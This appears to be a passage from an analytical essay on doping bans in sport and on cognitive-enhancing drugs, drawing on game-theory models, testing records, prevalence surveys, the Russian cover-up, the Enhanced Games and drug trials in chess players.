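A collapse also depends on what competitors believe about each other. Schelling notes that people can't see some of each other's choices, such as whether someone is vaccinated. Doping can spread in secret without alarming clean athletes, but a scandal may convince them that they are the only ones still clean. Haugen and colleagues cite the idea that harsh sanctions can encourage doping, because athletes take them as a sign that doping is common.

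### Guilt and fair play

Moral norms can also create two stable outcomes. Leadbetter discusses a model by the economist Nicolas Eber in which athletes feel guilty about doping against a clean rival but not against a doped one. In the game between Alice and Bob, doping against a clean rival brought 70, compared with 50 for staying clean. If guilt reduces that 70 by more than 20, neither has a reason to dope first, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem.

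Such a norm is fragile. Suppose that guilt lowers the payoff from doping by 25, and that Alice thinks Bob has a 50% chance of doping. Doping brings her 45 if he is clean and 20 if he dopes, an average of 32.5. Staying clean brings her 50 if he is clean and nothing if he dopes, an average of 25, and less if she resents losing to a cheat. So she dopes, although she would have stayed clean if she had trusted Bob. Leadbetter notes that in experiments with games of this type, people more often end up at the safer but worse outcome. He doubts that norms or sanctions would be enough alone, but thinks they might be enough together.

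### Favorites and underdogs

The models so far assume equally good athletes. When one is much better, a rival's compliance with the ban can make doping more valuable to the underdog but less valuable to the favorite. In one of Leadbetter's examples, the favorite would win 90% of clean contests. Doping raises the favorite's chance of winning by 40 percentage points if the underdog dopes, because it cancels the underdog's advantage from doping, but by only five points if the underdog is clean. The underdog gains 40 points by doping against a clean favorite and only five against a doped one.

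If the prize is 100 and doping costs 35, no fixed pair of choices is stable. When neither dopes, the underdog wants to start. The favorite then wants to dope too, which makes doping pointless for the underdog. Once the underdog stops, the favorite has no reason to continue. In equilibrium, both choose at random, with the underdog doping with probability 6/7 and the favorite with probability 1/7.

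Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, analyzed such contests and found no equilibrium in which the opportunity to dope leaves either athlete better off. He then added rules like those of the International Olympic Committee, under which anyone who fails a test is disqualified and faces the same penalty, whether he won or lost. For some parameter values, as the penalty rises, both athletes dope at first, then only the favorite, then both choose at random, then only the underdog dopes, and finally neither does. In the range where both choose at random, a harsher penalty makes the underdog more likely to dope, partly because a losing underdog now gets the prize if the favorite fails the test.

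Uniform penalties also work less well when clean athletes can fail the test. An underdog whose expected winnings are only 2, and who has a 5% chance of failing while clean, will not compete if the penalty exceeds 40. A penalty low enough to keep him in the contest may be too low to deter him from doping. Berentsen proposes making the penalty depend on the result, for example by punishing only winners who fail the test. A clean underdog is then unlikely to be punished, because he seldom wins, while a doped underdog faces the penalty if doping helps him win. This arrangement also needs fewer tests. However, the model has only one prize. In a real sport, punishing only champions would let off an athlete who dopes merely to make the team.

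### Why competitors want a ban on themselves

After a blow from a hockey stick badly injured Ted Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969, *Newsweek* asked why players did not wear helmets. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but he didn't because the others didn't. He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Another player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one no matter what anybody said. Schelling reports that television viewers in Boston could see that Awrey still didn't.

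Hockey players thought a helmet put them at a slight disadvantage. A 2005 Taipei Times column about Schelling's work says they almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret, though it cites no particular vote. The National Hockey League introduced such a rule in 1979.

The philosopher Chwang, in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*, makes the same argument about drugs. He thinks a rational athlete would rank the possible rules like this, from best to worst:

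1. Only I may dope.
2. Nobody may dope.
3. Everybody may dope.
4. Everybody except me may dope.

Each athlete would most like to be allowed to dope while his rivals are not, but a sports body can't give every athlete that advantage and should not favor some over others. It can therefore either ban doping for everyone or allow it for everyone. All the athletes prefer the ban, because universal doping harms their health without giving anyone an edge. Chwang concludes that large private sports organizations should ban doping if they can enforce the ban.

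The condition about enforcement matters because a clean athlete could reasonably support a strict ban and oppose a weak one. In the ten-athlete contest with one prize, if there is no ban and doping causes health damage valued at 5, everybody dopes and can expect 10 − 5 = 5. Under a perfect ban, each could expect 10. But if the ban adds an expected sanction of only 10, the total expected loss from doping is 15. Three athletes dope, as before, and the seven clean ones can each expect about 4.5, slightly less than when doping was allowed.

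A voluntary pact has a similar problem. Without any ban, seven athletes who agreed to abstain would also get about 4.5 each, so the pact would leave them worse off. Eight is the smallest group that would benefit. Each member could expect about 5.6, while each of the two outsiders could expect about 27.8, or 22.8 after subtracting the 5 in damage to health. Schelling treats the existence of such a minimum group size as a basic feature of these dilemmas.

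Major League Baseball, which had no steroid testing for major league players in 2002, provides some evidence of what competitors want. In Sports Illustrated's *A Testy Issue* (2002), former outfielder Chad Curtis said that some steroid users favored testing because they took the drugs only to keep up with other players. In a *USA Today* survey cited by CBS News, 79% of players said they would agree to independent testing. TribLive's *Steroid issue clouds All-Star Game* gives another *USA Today* figure, that 44% felt pressure to take steroids. The 79% figure may overstate support for testing, because a player who publicly opposed it might have looked guilty.

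The players' union resisted testing, citing privacy. Some players wanted testing but did not trust the team owners. The pitcher Curt Schilling, for example, feared that a team might use a positive result to get out of an expensive contract.

In 2003 the league and the union ran anonymous tests without penalties, and agreed that mandatory testing with penalties would follow if more than 5% were positive. A refusal counted as a positive. According to Now I Know's *The Baseball Steroid Testing Loophole of 2003*, which retells newspaper reports, 16 Chicago White Sox players planned to refuse to help push the total over the threshold, but the union talked them out of it. A commentator at Baseball Prospectus doubted the story at the time. If the story is true, these players were willing to be counted as dopers to get a ban on doping. Their plan proved unnecessary because more than 5% of the tests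 were positive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baseball to Impose Penalties for Steroid Use* (2003).

Recreational drug users rarely campaign to be drug tested. Some heroin users who want to quit may welcome a ban to help them resist their cravings, but their reason doesn't depend on whether other users quit too.

### Objections to the dilemma argument

The same reasoning seems to justify a ban on training. Haugen shows that training has the same payoffs as doping: it takes effort and helps an athlete win, but the edge disappears if everybody does it. He extends the point to diets, better coaches and faster shoes. Chwang replies that athletes enjoy some training and that spectators would lose interest in untrained players. Enforcement also differs, because a laboratory can test for any trace of a drug as cheaply as for a high dose, while limits on training would require somebody to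 watch the athletes. Chwang finds limits reasonable where training does serious harm, and American college sports already restrict practice time to protect students' education.

This is a good defense of doping bans, but it relies on facts about drugs and training that are not part of the dilemma. The dilemma shows only that competitors could gain from a mutual limit. Whether they do depends on how much they value the good apart from its competitive effects, and on how much enforcement costs.

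A related objection is that many advantage goods have absolute benefits, meaning benefits that remain even when everyone has the good. Chwang accepts this for music. A performer who takes a beta-blocker to calm her nerves may play better, and audiences value the better playing even if every other musician takes one too. Chwang limits his argument to sports in which people care mainly about who wins.

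Baseball players may support testing for one performance-enhancing drug but not another. Curtis polled his Texas Rangers teammates and put support for steroid testing at over 50%, but thought only 10% would accept testing for amphetamines, which players had used for decades. Amphetamines may also give an edge, but a tired player midway through a long season may want them even if his opponents go without, which would explain the difference. This was an informal poll in one clubhouse, and habit may also explain the result.

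Doping also helps some athletes more than others, so those who respond best might prefer that everybody be free to dope. Chwang doubts that athletes can know in advance whether they will be among them. Even if they could, he argues, most would still lose. If three of a hundred runners win prizes, at most three would prefer permission to a ban. But this reply means giving up the claim that all competitors want the ban. The majority would be imposing it on the three who would win under free doping, and those three have no reason to consent just because others comply.

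Another objection is that sports tolerate many dangers, such as concussion and fast descents in cycling, and that a small dose of some banned drugs may be fairly safe. Chwang answers that organizers do limit other dangers, and that athletes allowed small doses would keep raising them to stay competitive. He accepts that his argument gives no reason to ban a cheap, harmless drug. The argument therefore supports a narrower ban than one on everything that improves performance.

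### Sellers, addicts and ambition

In the standard model of the drug market, sellers also compete, so when the police remove some of them, the price can rise and the rest earn more on each sale. Similarly, in the ten-athlete contest, each doper gained more when fewer athletes doped. Leadbetter's winner-takes-all model resembles a competitive market in another way, because more athletes start doping until the expected gain has almost disappeared.

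A ban on a pleasure good can increase the rewards of evasion for sellers, but the typical buyer pays more for the same experience. A ban on an advantage good can raise the gain before costs for both users and sellers. The hypothesis that bans on advantage goods create stronger incentives for evasion is therefore more plausible for users than for sellers.

Haugen doubts that dilemmas like the one in doping are common in ordinary business. In his model, the prize must be more than twice the cost, a return above 100%, which he thinks is rare outside sport and the arts, except perhaps for oil and drug cartels. But that threshold comes from a model with two competitors. If ten equal firms compete for a single prize, and a costly step guarantees victory over rivals who don't take it, the first firm to take it raises its chance of winning from 10% to 100%. The step is then profitable if the prize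 exceeds its cost by more than about 11%. Such dilemmas may therefore be common wherever many rivals pursue one large prize.

None of this shows that ambition is stronger than the desire for a drug. The models describe how the value of doping changes as rivals comply, but how large that value is depends on the prize. A person in heroin withdrawal may accept risks that would deter most athletes. The usual evidence for athletes' extreme ambition is a survey from the early 1980s by Bob Goldman, in which about half said they would take a drug that guaranteed sporting success but killed them within five years. Leadbetter notes that many researchers now consider this figure a gross overestimate. The survey question was also hypothetical, whereas heroin users regularly risk death.

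## Doping in sport: what testing catches and what it misses

Hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what athletes do under a real ban, but researchers also have drug tests, blood samples and anonymous surveys. Anti-doping rules are the clearest case of a limit on all competitors' use of a good that gives an advantage, and an outside body checks that athletes comply.

The Olympic movement helped to set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999 after a series of scandals. According to Kayser and Broers (2012), in *The Olympics and harm reduction?*, the International Olympic Committee and national governments each pay half of WADA's budget. WADA writes the rules and the list of banned substances, while sports federations and national agencies do most of the testing.

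### How enforcement works

Testers take urine and blood samples at competitions, and they also visit athletes without warning at other times because some drugs, such as steroids, help an athlete train harder months before a race. Leading athletes must therefore tell the authorities where they will be every day of the year, and be available at a stated place for one hour each day. Missing three tests is itself an offense. The British sprinter Christine Ohuruogu served a one-year ban for it in 2006, although she had passed other tests in the same period. Athletes are also responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, however it got there.

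Since 2009 some sports have also used the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's blood values and, in a later version, steroid values. *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* explains that the software starts with the normal range for the population and adjusts it to the athlete as results accumulate. Officials use an unusual change to decide whom to test, or treat it as evidence of doping in itself. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 violations established from such evidence.

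Indirect evidence can also lead to bans for innocent athletes. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein never failed a drug test but received a two-year ban in 2009 because her count of young red blood cells fluctuated. Kayser and Broers think she very likely has an inherited blood anomaly.

Laboratories also keep samples so that they can test them again with better methods. The laboratory for the 2012 London Olympics planned to store some samples for eight years, and the limit is now ten. When laboratories retested London samples for the International Olympic Committee, they found more than 70 violations that had been missed the first time, and the committee withdrew about 30 medals. Many of these cases involved steroids whose traces laboratories had since learned to detect long after use.

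Stripping athletes of a title takes away what they doped to get, whereas a court cannot take back a heroin user's high. But the penalty comes late, when the athlete may already have had years of prize money and sponsorship. The clean rival who is then awarded the medal has missed the ceremony.

### How athletes adapt

Laboratories mostly find only the substances they look for. In 2003 the British sprinter Dwain Chambers tested positive for THG, a steroid that a clandestine laboratory had designed for doping. Anti-doping laboratories had not known THG existed until a coach sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a syringe with traces of it.

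Athletes who dope also change methods when a new test appears. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Many dopers returned to blood transfusions once laboratories could detect EPO, according to *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020).

Enforcement pushes smugglers of recreational drugs toward stronger products, but it pushes athletes toward smaller doses because they have to hide a drug's effects on their bodies. This difference favors doping bans up to a point, but Smith and Stewart (2015) argue in *Why the war on drugs in sport will never be won* that strict testing also leads athletes to try more dangerous substances and combinations.

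### How many athletes dope

About 1–2% of samples test positive in a typical year. This could mean that few athletes dope or that most athletes who dope pass the tests. To find out which, WADA brought together researchers in 2011 who surveyed athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes about doping. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the question was whether the athlete had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. This protected the athletes because the researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question it answered.

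They could still work out the total. About 67.1% of athletes should have got the doping question. The other 32.9% should have said "yes" half the time, which contributes about 16.5 percentage points of "yes" answers whether or not anyone dopes. So

share who doped = (share of "yes" answers − 0.165) / 0.671.

If 45.7% of all answers are "yes", for example, the formula gives 43.6%, the estimate for the world championships. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%. Athletes who answered very fast said "yes" more often, perhaps because they tapped through the screens without reading. Leaving out the fastest 30% or more lowered the estimates to 30–31% for the world championships and 45–49% for the Pan-Arab Games.

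The researchers tried another method at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one that said they had doped, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement was true for about half of people, so the average should be 2 if nobody had doped and 2.2 if 20% had.

At the world championships the average was only about 1.8, which would give an impossible doping rate of minus 20%. Many athletes must have miscounted or deliberately given a low number, and the estimate depends on which they did. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (*Hidden figures*, 2022) assumed that some ignored the instructions and picked one of the three lowest answers at random. On that assumption, 32% of athletes at the world championships answered this way and 21.2% had doped. The doping estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 10.6%.

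Six of the original survey's researchers replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that the athletes had to add up in their heads how many statements were true of them. If the athletes left out about 27% of the true statements at the world championships and 20% at the Pan-Arab Games, the same answers imply that at least 36.7% and 39.9% of them, respectively, had doped.

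| Method | World championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests at the event | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday method, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Birthday method, without the fastest answers | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Counting method, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, reply by Ulrich and colleagues | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

A control question gives some reason to prefer the higher figures for the Pan-Arab Games. Researchers also asked athletes there about vitamins and other legal supplements, which other studies found about 70% of elite athletes take. The birthday method gave 70.1%, while the counting method, under Petróczi and colleagues' analysis, gave 8.6%, which is hard to believe.

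The world championships survey did not include the control question, and the assumptions of Petróczi and colleagues fit its answers better than those in the reply. The birthday method also has the weakness that people who answer at random say "yes" half the time, which pulls the estimate toward 50%. Ulrich and colleagues calculated that if 20% of athletes had done this, their results would shift by less than two percentage points. The shift is small partly because their results were already near 50%, and the error is larger if the true rate is low. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, found that an average of 29% of people did not follow the instructions in such surveys. If 29% answered at random and 22% really doped, the birthday method would report about 30%.

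It is defensible to estimate that anywhere from about a fifth to two-fifths of athletes at the 2011 world championships had doped. Blood samples from the same event suggest the lower half of that range. Faiss and colleagues estimated that 18% of the endurance athletes had used blood doping, which excludes steroids and most other drugs.

In a newer analysis, Sagoe and colleagues pooled 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in samples covering several sports had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 8.9–21.1%). Most of the studies were European, and the athletes ranged from club members to international competitors, so a lower figure than at a world championships would be expected. Petróczi and three others on the team had also produced the lower 2022 estimates for the 2011 events, but the pooled figure is based mostly on other researchers' surveys.

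Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,398 American athletes anonymously online for *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something banned in the past year. The largest category was cannabis in competition, at 4.2%, and only 2.9% reported substances or methods used mainly for doping. Some dopers probably lied, since the questions were direct and the American anti-doping agency had announced the survey.

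All these estimates are well above the rate of positive tests. Sagoe and colleagues estimate that 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes are sanctioned each year. If 14% dope, a doper's chance of a sanction is roughly 5% a year. With the standard four-year ban for intentional doping, a doper can expect about one banned year for every five years of doping. Marijuana sellers in the United States could expect to spend about one year in prison for every 40 years of selling, so athletes face much closer policing, though a ban from sport is a milder penalty than prison.

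### Whether enforcement changed behavior

Anabolic steroids help women throwers a great deal, and athletics introduced regular out-of-competition testing around 1990. The winning throw in the women's Olympic shot put fell from 22.24 meters in 1988 to 21.06 in 1992 and 20.56 in 1996, and was 20.00 in 2024. Athletes normally improve over the decades, so a fall of two meters suggests that the champions of the 1980s took far more steroids than their successors. Testing doesn't explain the whole decline, because East Germany's state doping program ended with the country in 1990.

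The evidence on the biological passport is weaker. Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping in athletics to fall after the passport's introduction in 2011. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping that year and 15% in 2013, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their method compares the blood values of a whole group with those expected from clean and doped athletes, so it can't easily distinguish smaller doses from fewer dopers.

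The averages hide large differences between countries, which the researchers did not name. In 2011 the estimate was 74% for one country, 89% for another and zero for several. By 2013 the first two had fallen to 9% and 25%. Each figure is based on a few dozen athletes at most, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, doping seems to have been common in some national teams and rare in others.

### Professional cycling

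Cycling is the best candidate for a whole sport that collapsed into doping. Professional riders began using EPO around 1990, and laboratories had no test for it until 2000. The United States Anti-Doping Agency concluded in 2012 that 20 of the 21 podium places in the Tour de France from 1999 to 2005 went to riders with direct ties to likely doping. Several of Lance Armstrong's former teammates testified that they started doping because they could not otherwise keep up or keep their places on the team. Smith and Stewart cite a study in which banned athletes gave similar reasons. Another researcher calls this motive "defensive doping".

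Kayser and Broers, by contrast, write that in virtually every year of the last century the Tour's winner or runners-up doped or were under strong suspicion, so a clean Tour would be something new. If so, cyclists were not generally complying with doping bans before EPO arrived. But older stimulants gave a smaller advantage than EPO, and a talented rider could more easily win without them. EPO probably changed cycling from a sport in which many riders doped to one in which riders had to dope to keep their jobs.

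The recovery began in 1997 with a limit on the drug's effect. The cycling union stopped riders from starting if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood by volume, a share called the hematocrit. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* describes how this rule removed the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia just before the finish. Riders could still dope up to the limit, and those with a lower natural hematocrit had more room to do so. A rider with a natural value of 42% could raise it by almost a fifth, while one at 47% could raise it by only a sixteenth. The passport closes much of this gap by comparing each rider's blood values with that rider's own earlier results.

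Cycling's own data show that extreme blood values became much rarer after the early 2000s. *Comparison of the Hematological Profile of Elite Road Cyclists* reports a consensus that doping had become less common, though nobody knows by how much. In interviews for an independent commission's 2015 report, one person in the sport thought that 90% of professionals still doped and another said 20%. Interviewees also said that doping now brought smaller gains, which gave clean riders a chance.

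This is probably the ban's main achievement in cycling. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* likewise suggests that the passport deterred athletes by reducing the scale of their doping. Smaller doses are safer. In a sport that has collapsed, they also weaken the pressure on everybody else to dope, because a clean rider can keep his job once a doped rival is only slightly faster.

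### When the enforcer cheats

A doping ban can fail when the people who enforce it help athletes evade it, as happened in Russia. After a Russian runner and her husband, a former anti-doping official, spoke to German television in 2014, WADA commissioned a series of investigations. The Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had benefited from a state cover-up between 2011 and 2015. The Moscow laboratory told the sports ministry about positive tests, officials decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory then reported those athletes' samples as clean. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, members of the security service helped swap athletes' urine for clean samples.

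WADA relies on national agencies and laboratories whose governments are also competitors. This weakness has no close parallel in a ban on a pleasure good. Police who take bribes from drug dealers betray their employer, whereas the Russian officials were serving a state that wanted the medals.

Possible tampering at the Moscow laboratory also makes some of the research less certain. The laboratory analyzed the 2013 blood samples that Faiss and colleagues used to measure the effect of the passport. The researchers corrected for a general shift in the Moscow values, but that could not correct for selective tampering. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with those samples.

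Other countries kept the rules, and many of their athletes and agencies demanded Russia's exclusion. Russians competed at several Olympics without their flag. But the punishment was uneven. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes of doping at Sochi for lack of evidence. WADA later found that somebody had altered the Moscow laboratory's data and banned Russia for four years, which the court cut to two.

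### The war on doping and the war on drugs

Kayser and Broers argue that anti-doping policy repeats the mistakes of drug prohibition. Both policies aim at complete abstinence, which they consider unattainable, and both have brought surveillance, black markets and criminal laws. Anti-doping also punishes many people who were not trying to cheat. Kayser and Broers cite a review of 40 doping cases in tennis from 2003 to 2007, in which only 13 players had taken the substance to improve their performance. Anti-doping policy has also spread beyond elite sport. Danish gyms that join the national program let testers take urine from ordinary customers, and 20–25% of those samples contain steroids.

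Some critics of current doping rules would replace abstinence with a shorter list of banned drugs and limits that protect health, such as a maximum hematocrit. They admit that athletes would "cheat a bit" around such limits.

The proposal works better for people who use steroids at the gym than for competitive athletes. A man who takes steroids for his looks is using something close to a recreational drug, and British clinics that give steroid users clean syringes and medical advice have reached many people who had not seen a doctor about their use before. Similarly, a heroin user with a safe legal supply has little reason to buy from a dealer. But a cyclist who may legally raise his hematocrit to 50% still gains by going to 52% if his rivals stop at the limit. Sports bodies would have to keep testing, and every athlete would be under pressure to dope up to the limit.

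Enforcement is also easier in sport. The American anti-doping agency tested 3,229 athletes in 2021, about as many people as sell cocaine in a metropolitan area of one million. It knows their names and can exclude them from the only contests where the advantage matters much.

Smith and Stewart, who also want to put athletes' health ahead of punishment, concede that zero tolerance probably reduces doping. They warn against assuming that doping resembles recreational drug use. They also say that punitive deterrence does not work, but their own interviews suggest otherwise. Many elite athletes told them they would try any performance-enhancing substance that was not banned. One teenage gymnast with little regard for her health took painkillers by the handful, but she obeyed the banned list. She checked it constantly and was delighted when a stronger painkiller came off it.

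Perhaps one in seven competitive athletes dopes, which is far higher than the share of Americans who use heroin. The doping ban could still be at least as effective as the heroin ban, because most people would not want heroin even if it were legal, while cycling around 2000 suggests that nearly all the leading competitors in some sports would dope if they could do so safely.

### The Enhanced Games

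On May 24, 2026, a company staged the Enhanced Games, a competition in Las Vegas that allowed doping, with 42 athletes in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. The organizers had promised a series of world records, but Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) reports one across 22 events. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50-meter freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds under the record, and won a $1 million bonus (Muller, *Enhanced Games*, 2026), but his time is not an official record.

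Three athletes who said they were clean won events at the Enhanced Games, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026). The winner of the women's 100 meters ran a time that would have been too slow to advance from several heats at the previous year's world championships (Mata, *Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026).

The results are weak evidence that doping hardly helps, because the event was not an experiment. The organizers did not assign drugs at random, so a clean winner may simply have been the better athlete. Most of the world's best stayed away, and dopers may have set some of the records the competitors had to beat. Even the one fast swim is hard to interpret. Gkolomeev wore a type of suit that, according to McDonald's *Sport or circus?*, official competitions have banned for about 15 years, and he had already swum a similar time in a demonstration.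 An advantage too small to show up in such a mixed field could still decide an Olympic final, where 0.07 seconds often separates the medals.

The organizers assumed in their publicity that doping is already widespread in ordinary sport, but *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* concludes that most athletes under WADA's rules probably don't dope. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* warns that people can pick whichever survey estimate suits their argument.

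Exclusion from official sport is the main penalty for doping, and it will deter fewer athletes if they can earn more in a league that allows doping. The Enhanced Games may offer that alternative. Murphy's report for ESPN, *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (2026), describes the athletes' pay as life-changing. The American swimmer Hunter Armstrong, who raced clean at the event, told Stewart in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (2026) that eight national-team swimmers had asked him how to enter next time.

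## Cognitive enhancers: a good that fits neither kind cleanly

Students and office workers also take drugs to perform better, but almost nobody tests them for it. The usual drugs are amphetamine (sold as Adderall) and methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which they prescribe for narcolepsy.

*Adderall Misuse Falls Sharply Among Young Adults, Study Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a review of 64 studies in which about 35% of people who misused ADHD drugs did so to concentrate, 31% to stay awake or alert, and 16% to get high or to counter the effects of other drugs. For people who want to get high, the drug is a pleasure good. The other motives are harder to classify. A medical student who concentrates better may overtake her classmates if the professor grades on a curve, but she may also learn more anatomy,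 which takes nothing from them. In the formula for advantage goods, both *a* and *b* are positive for her, and we can't tell which is larger just from knowing that she wanted to concentrate.

### The rules, and how often anyone enforces them

American law puts amphetamine and methylphenidate in Schedule II, the strictest category for drugs that doctors may prescribe, and modafinil in the looser Schedule IV. Possessing any of them without a prescription is a crime, but students trade them casually. Robertson (2026), in *A $6 Pill or a $1000 Diagnosis*, found New Zealand students advertising ADHD pills in group chats, while a private assessment for a legal prescription cost around $1,000 or more.

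In September 2011 Duke University declared that using prescription drugs without authorization to improve academic performance was cheating. Such use was already a drug offense. Students had proposed the change, much as some baseball players wanted steroid testing. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Conduct policy changes reflect drug abuse*, one student who advised on the rule expected it to deter people because a drug offense usually led only to treatment or counseling, whereas cheating could harm a student's academic reputation. But Stephen Bryan, who ran the conduct office, said violations would be hard to prove and that the students wanted "to at least symbolically make a statement".

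By the end of that semester, Bryan's office had received no reports of prescription drug abuse, the same as in the previous year. The dean of students called the change "relatively inconsequential" in the Duke Chronicle's *Adderall abuse continues despite ban*. At the nearby University of North Carolina, the penalty was at least a semester's suspension for possessing Adderall illegally and expulsion for selling it. The Daily Tar Heel's *Rude awakening* (2011) reports about three possession cases there in roughly seven months.

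Chess has a more formal ban. The World Chess Federation has had a drug testing policy since 1999. McClain (2017) explains in *Proven* that the federation adopted it to satisfy the International Olympic Committee, not because it thought chess had a drug problem. The banned list includes amphetamine, methylphenidate and modafinil, but *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* notes that players may use caffeine.

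Doping tests in chess are rare. Wessendorf (2026), in *Doping im Schachsport*, reports that testers took nine urine samples across three tournaments at a German chess event in 2022. By comparison, the 429 Germans who competed at the Paris Olympics underwent a total of 1,176 tests before the Games. The only positive test at a German chess championship was in 2017, for a blood pressure drug that can hide other substances. The player later produced a medical certificate and was not punished.

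At the 2008 Chess Olympiad, Vasyl Ivanchuk, then ranked third in the world, walked away from a drug test after a painful loss. A refusal counts as a positive test, so he faced a possible two-year ban, but he too escaped punishment. Wessendorf knows of no other doping cases in world chess. In esports, the organizer ESL announced random drug tests in 2015, after a professional player said his whole team had taken Adderall at a tournament.

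### How many people use them

The American figures below come from *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report* (Patrick, Miech and colleagues, 2026), the Australian figure from *Non‐Medical Use of Prescription Stimulants in Australia* (Johnson, Chan and colleagues, 2026), and the European figures from Wessendorf's review.

| Group | Sample | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US full-time college students aged 19–22 | roughly 800–1,600 | Stimulant medication without medical supervision, past year (2025) | 3.1% |
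| US high school graduates of the same age, not in college full time | roughly 500–1,700 | Same | 3.2% |
| Australians | 21,663 | Prescription stimulants without medical need, past year (2022–23) | 1.8% |
| Students in Zurich | 1,765 | Stimulants for studying | 4.7% |
| University students in Germany | 2,569 | Drugs to improve performance, past year | 20% |
| German club chess players | 1,924 | Cognitive doping in 2023 | 5.1% |

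The German student figure stands out partly because it comes from randomized response, the technique behind the birthday questions put to athletes, which can overstate a low rate. Another survey approached more than 7,000 adult chess players, of whom 38% responded. Randomized response gave an estimate that 8.9% had ever used prescription or illegal drugs to play better, while ordinary anonymous questionnaires gave 3.5%. The true rate is probably between the two.

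Thompson reports that the share of American adults under 30 who misused ADHD drugs fell from 7.5% in 2016 to 3.7% in 2023. A national shortage that began in 2022 may explain part of this, since at its worst nearly 72% of patients had trouble filling their prescriptions. More people may also have gotten their own prescriptions. The University of Michigan's *Nonmedical use of prescription ADHD drugs among teens has dropped* reports that medical use among American teenagers was less common than nonmedical use in 2005 but is now more common.

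A prescription doesn't rule out misuse, however. HealthDay (2025) describes a survey of 83,762 American adults in which 25.3% of those who used prescription stimulants reported misusing them.

### Whether the drugs work

*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which 39 male chess players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on different days. Neither the players nor the researchers knew what was given on which day. The players then played 15-minute games against a computer program set to match their strength. Across 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved results. Players thought for longer on all three drugs and lost more games by running out of time.

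When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, modafinil and methylphenidate did raise scores, by about 0.05 points a game. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, compares this to having the white pieces in every game. Over a nine-round tournament, the gain adds up to about half a point.

Leaving out the games lost on time makes the drugs look more effective than they were, because the drugs helped cause those losses. Players may also be most likely to run out of time in difficult positions that they would have lost anyway. But a classical tournament game lasts four or five hours, so slower thinking would do less harm there. A benefit in slow chess is plausible, but this trial did not test it.

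In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers a problem with no opponent. They had to choose the most valuable combination of items, which differed in weight and value, that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. Each volunteer did this after a placebo and after single doses of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil, in sessions at least a week apart.

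Volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But the average value of what they packed fell by roughly 0.3% of the best possible value. They also put in more effort. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack. On dextroamphetamine they spent about 19 seconds longer and made about seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could be due to chance.

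Volunteers gained less value per move on all three drugs. The drop was as large as if the problem had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. They tried more combinations but chose them less systematically.

People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlations ranged from −0.21 for dextroamphetamine to −0.55 for modafinil. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the drugs might slightly help weaker students and harm the best ones, so the students competing for top grades would have the least reason to take them.

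*Nonmedical Use of Stimulants Is Associated With Riskier Sexual Practices* reports a survey that fits this pattern. About 20% of students who currently misused stimulants had a grade average below 3.0, compared with 10% of those who never had misused them. But struggling students may be more likely to try the drugs, or heavy partying may explain both the misuse and the low grades.

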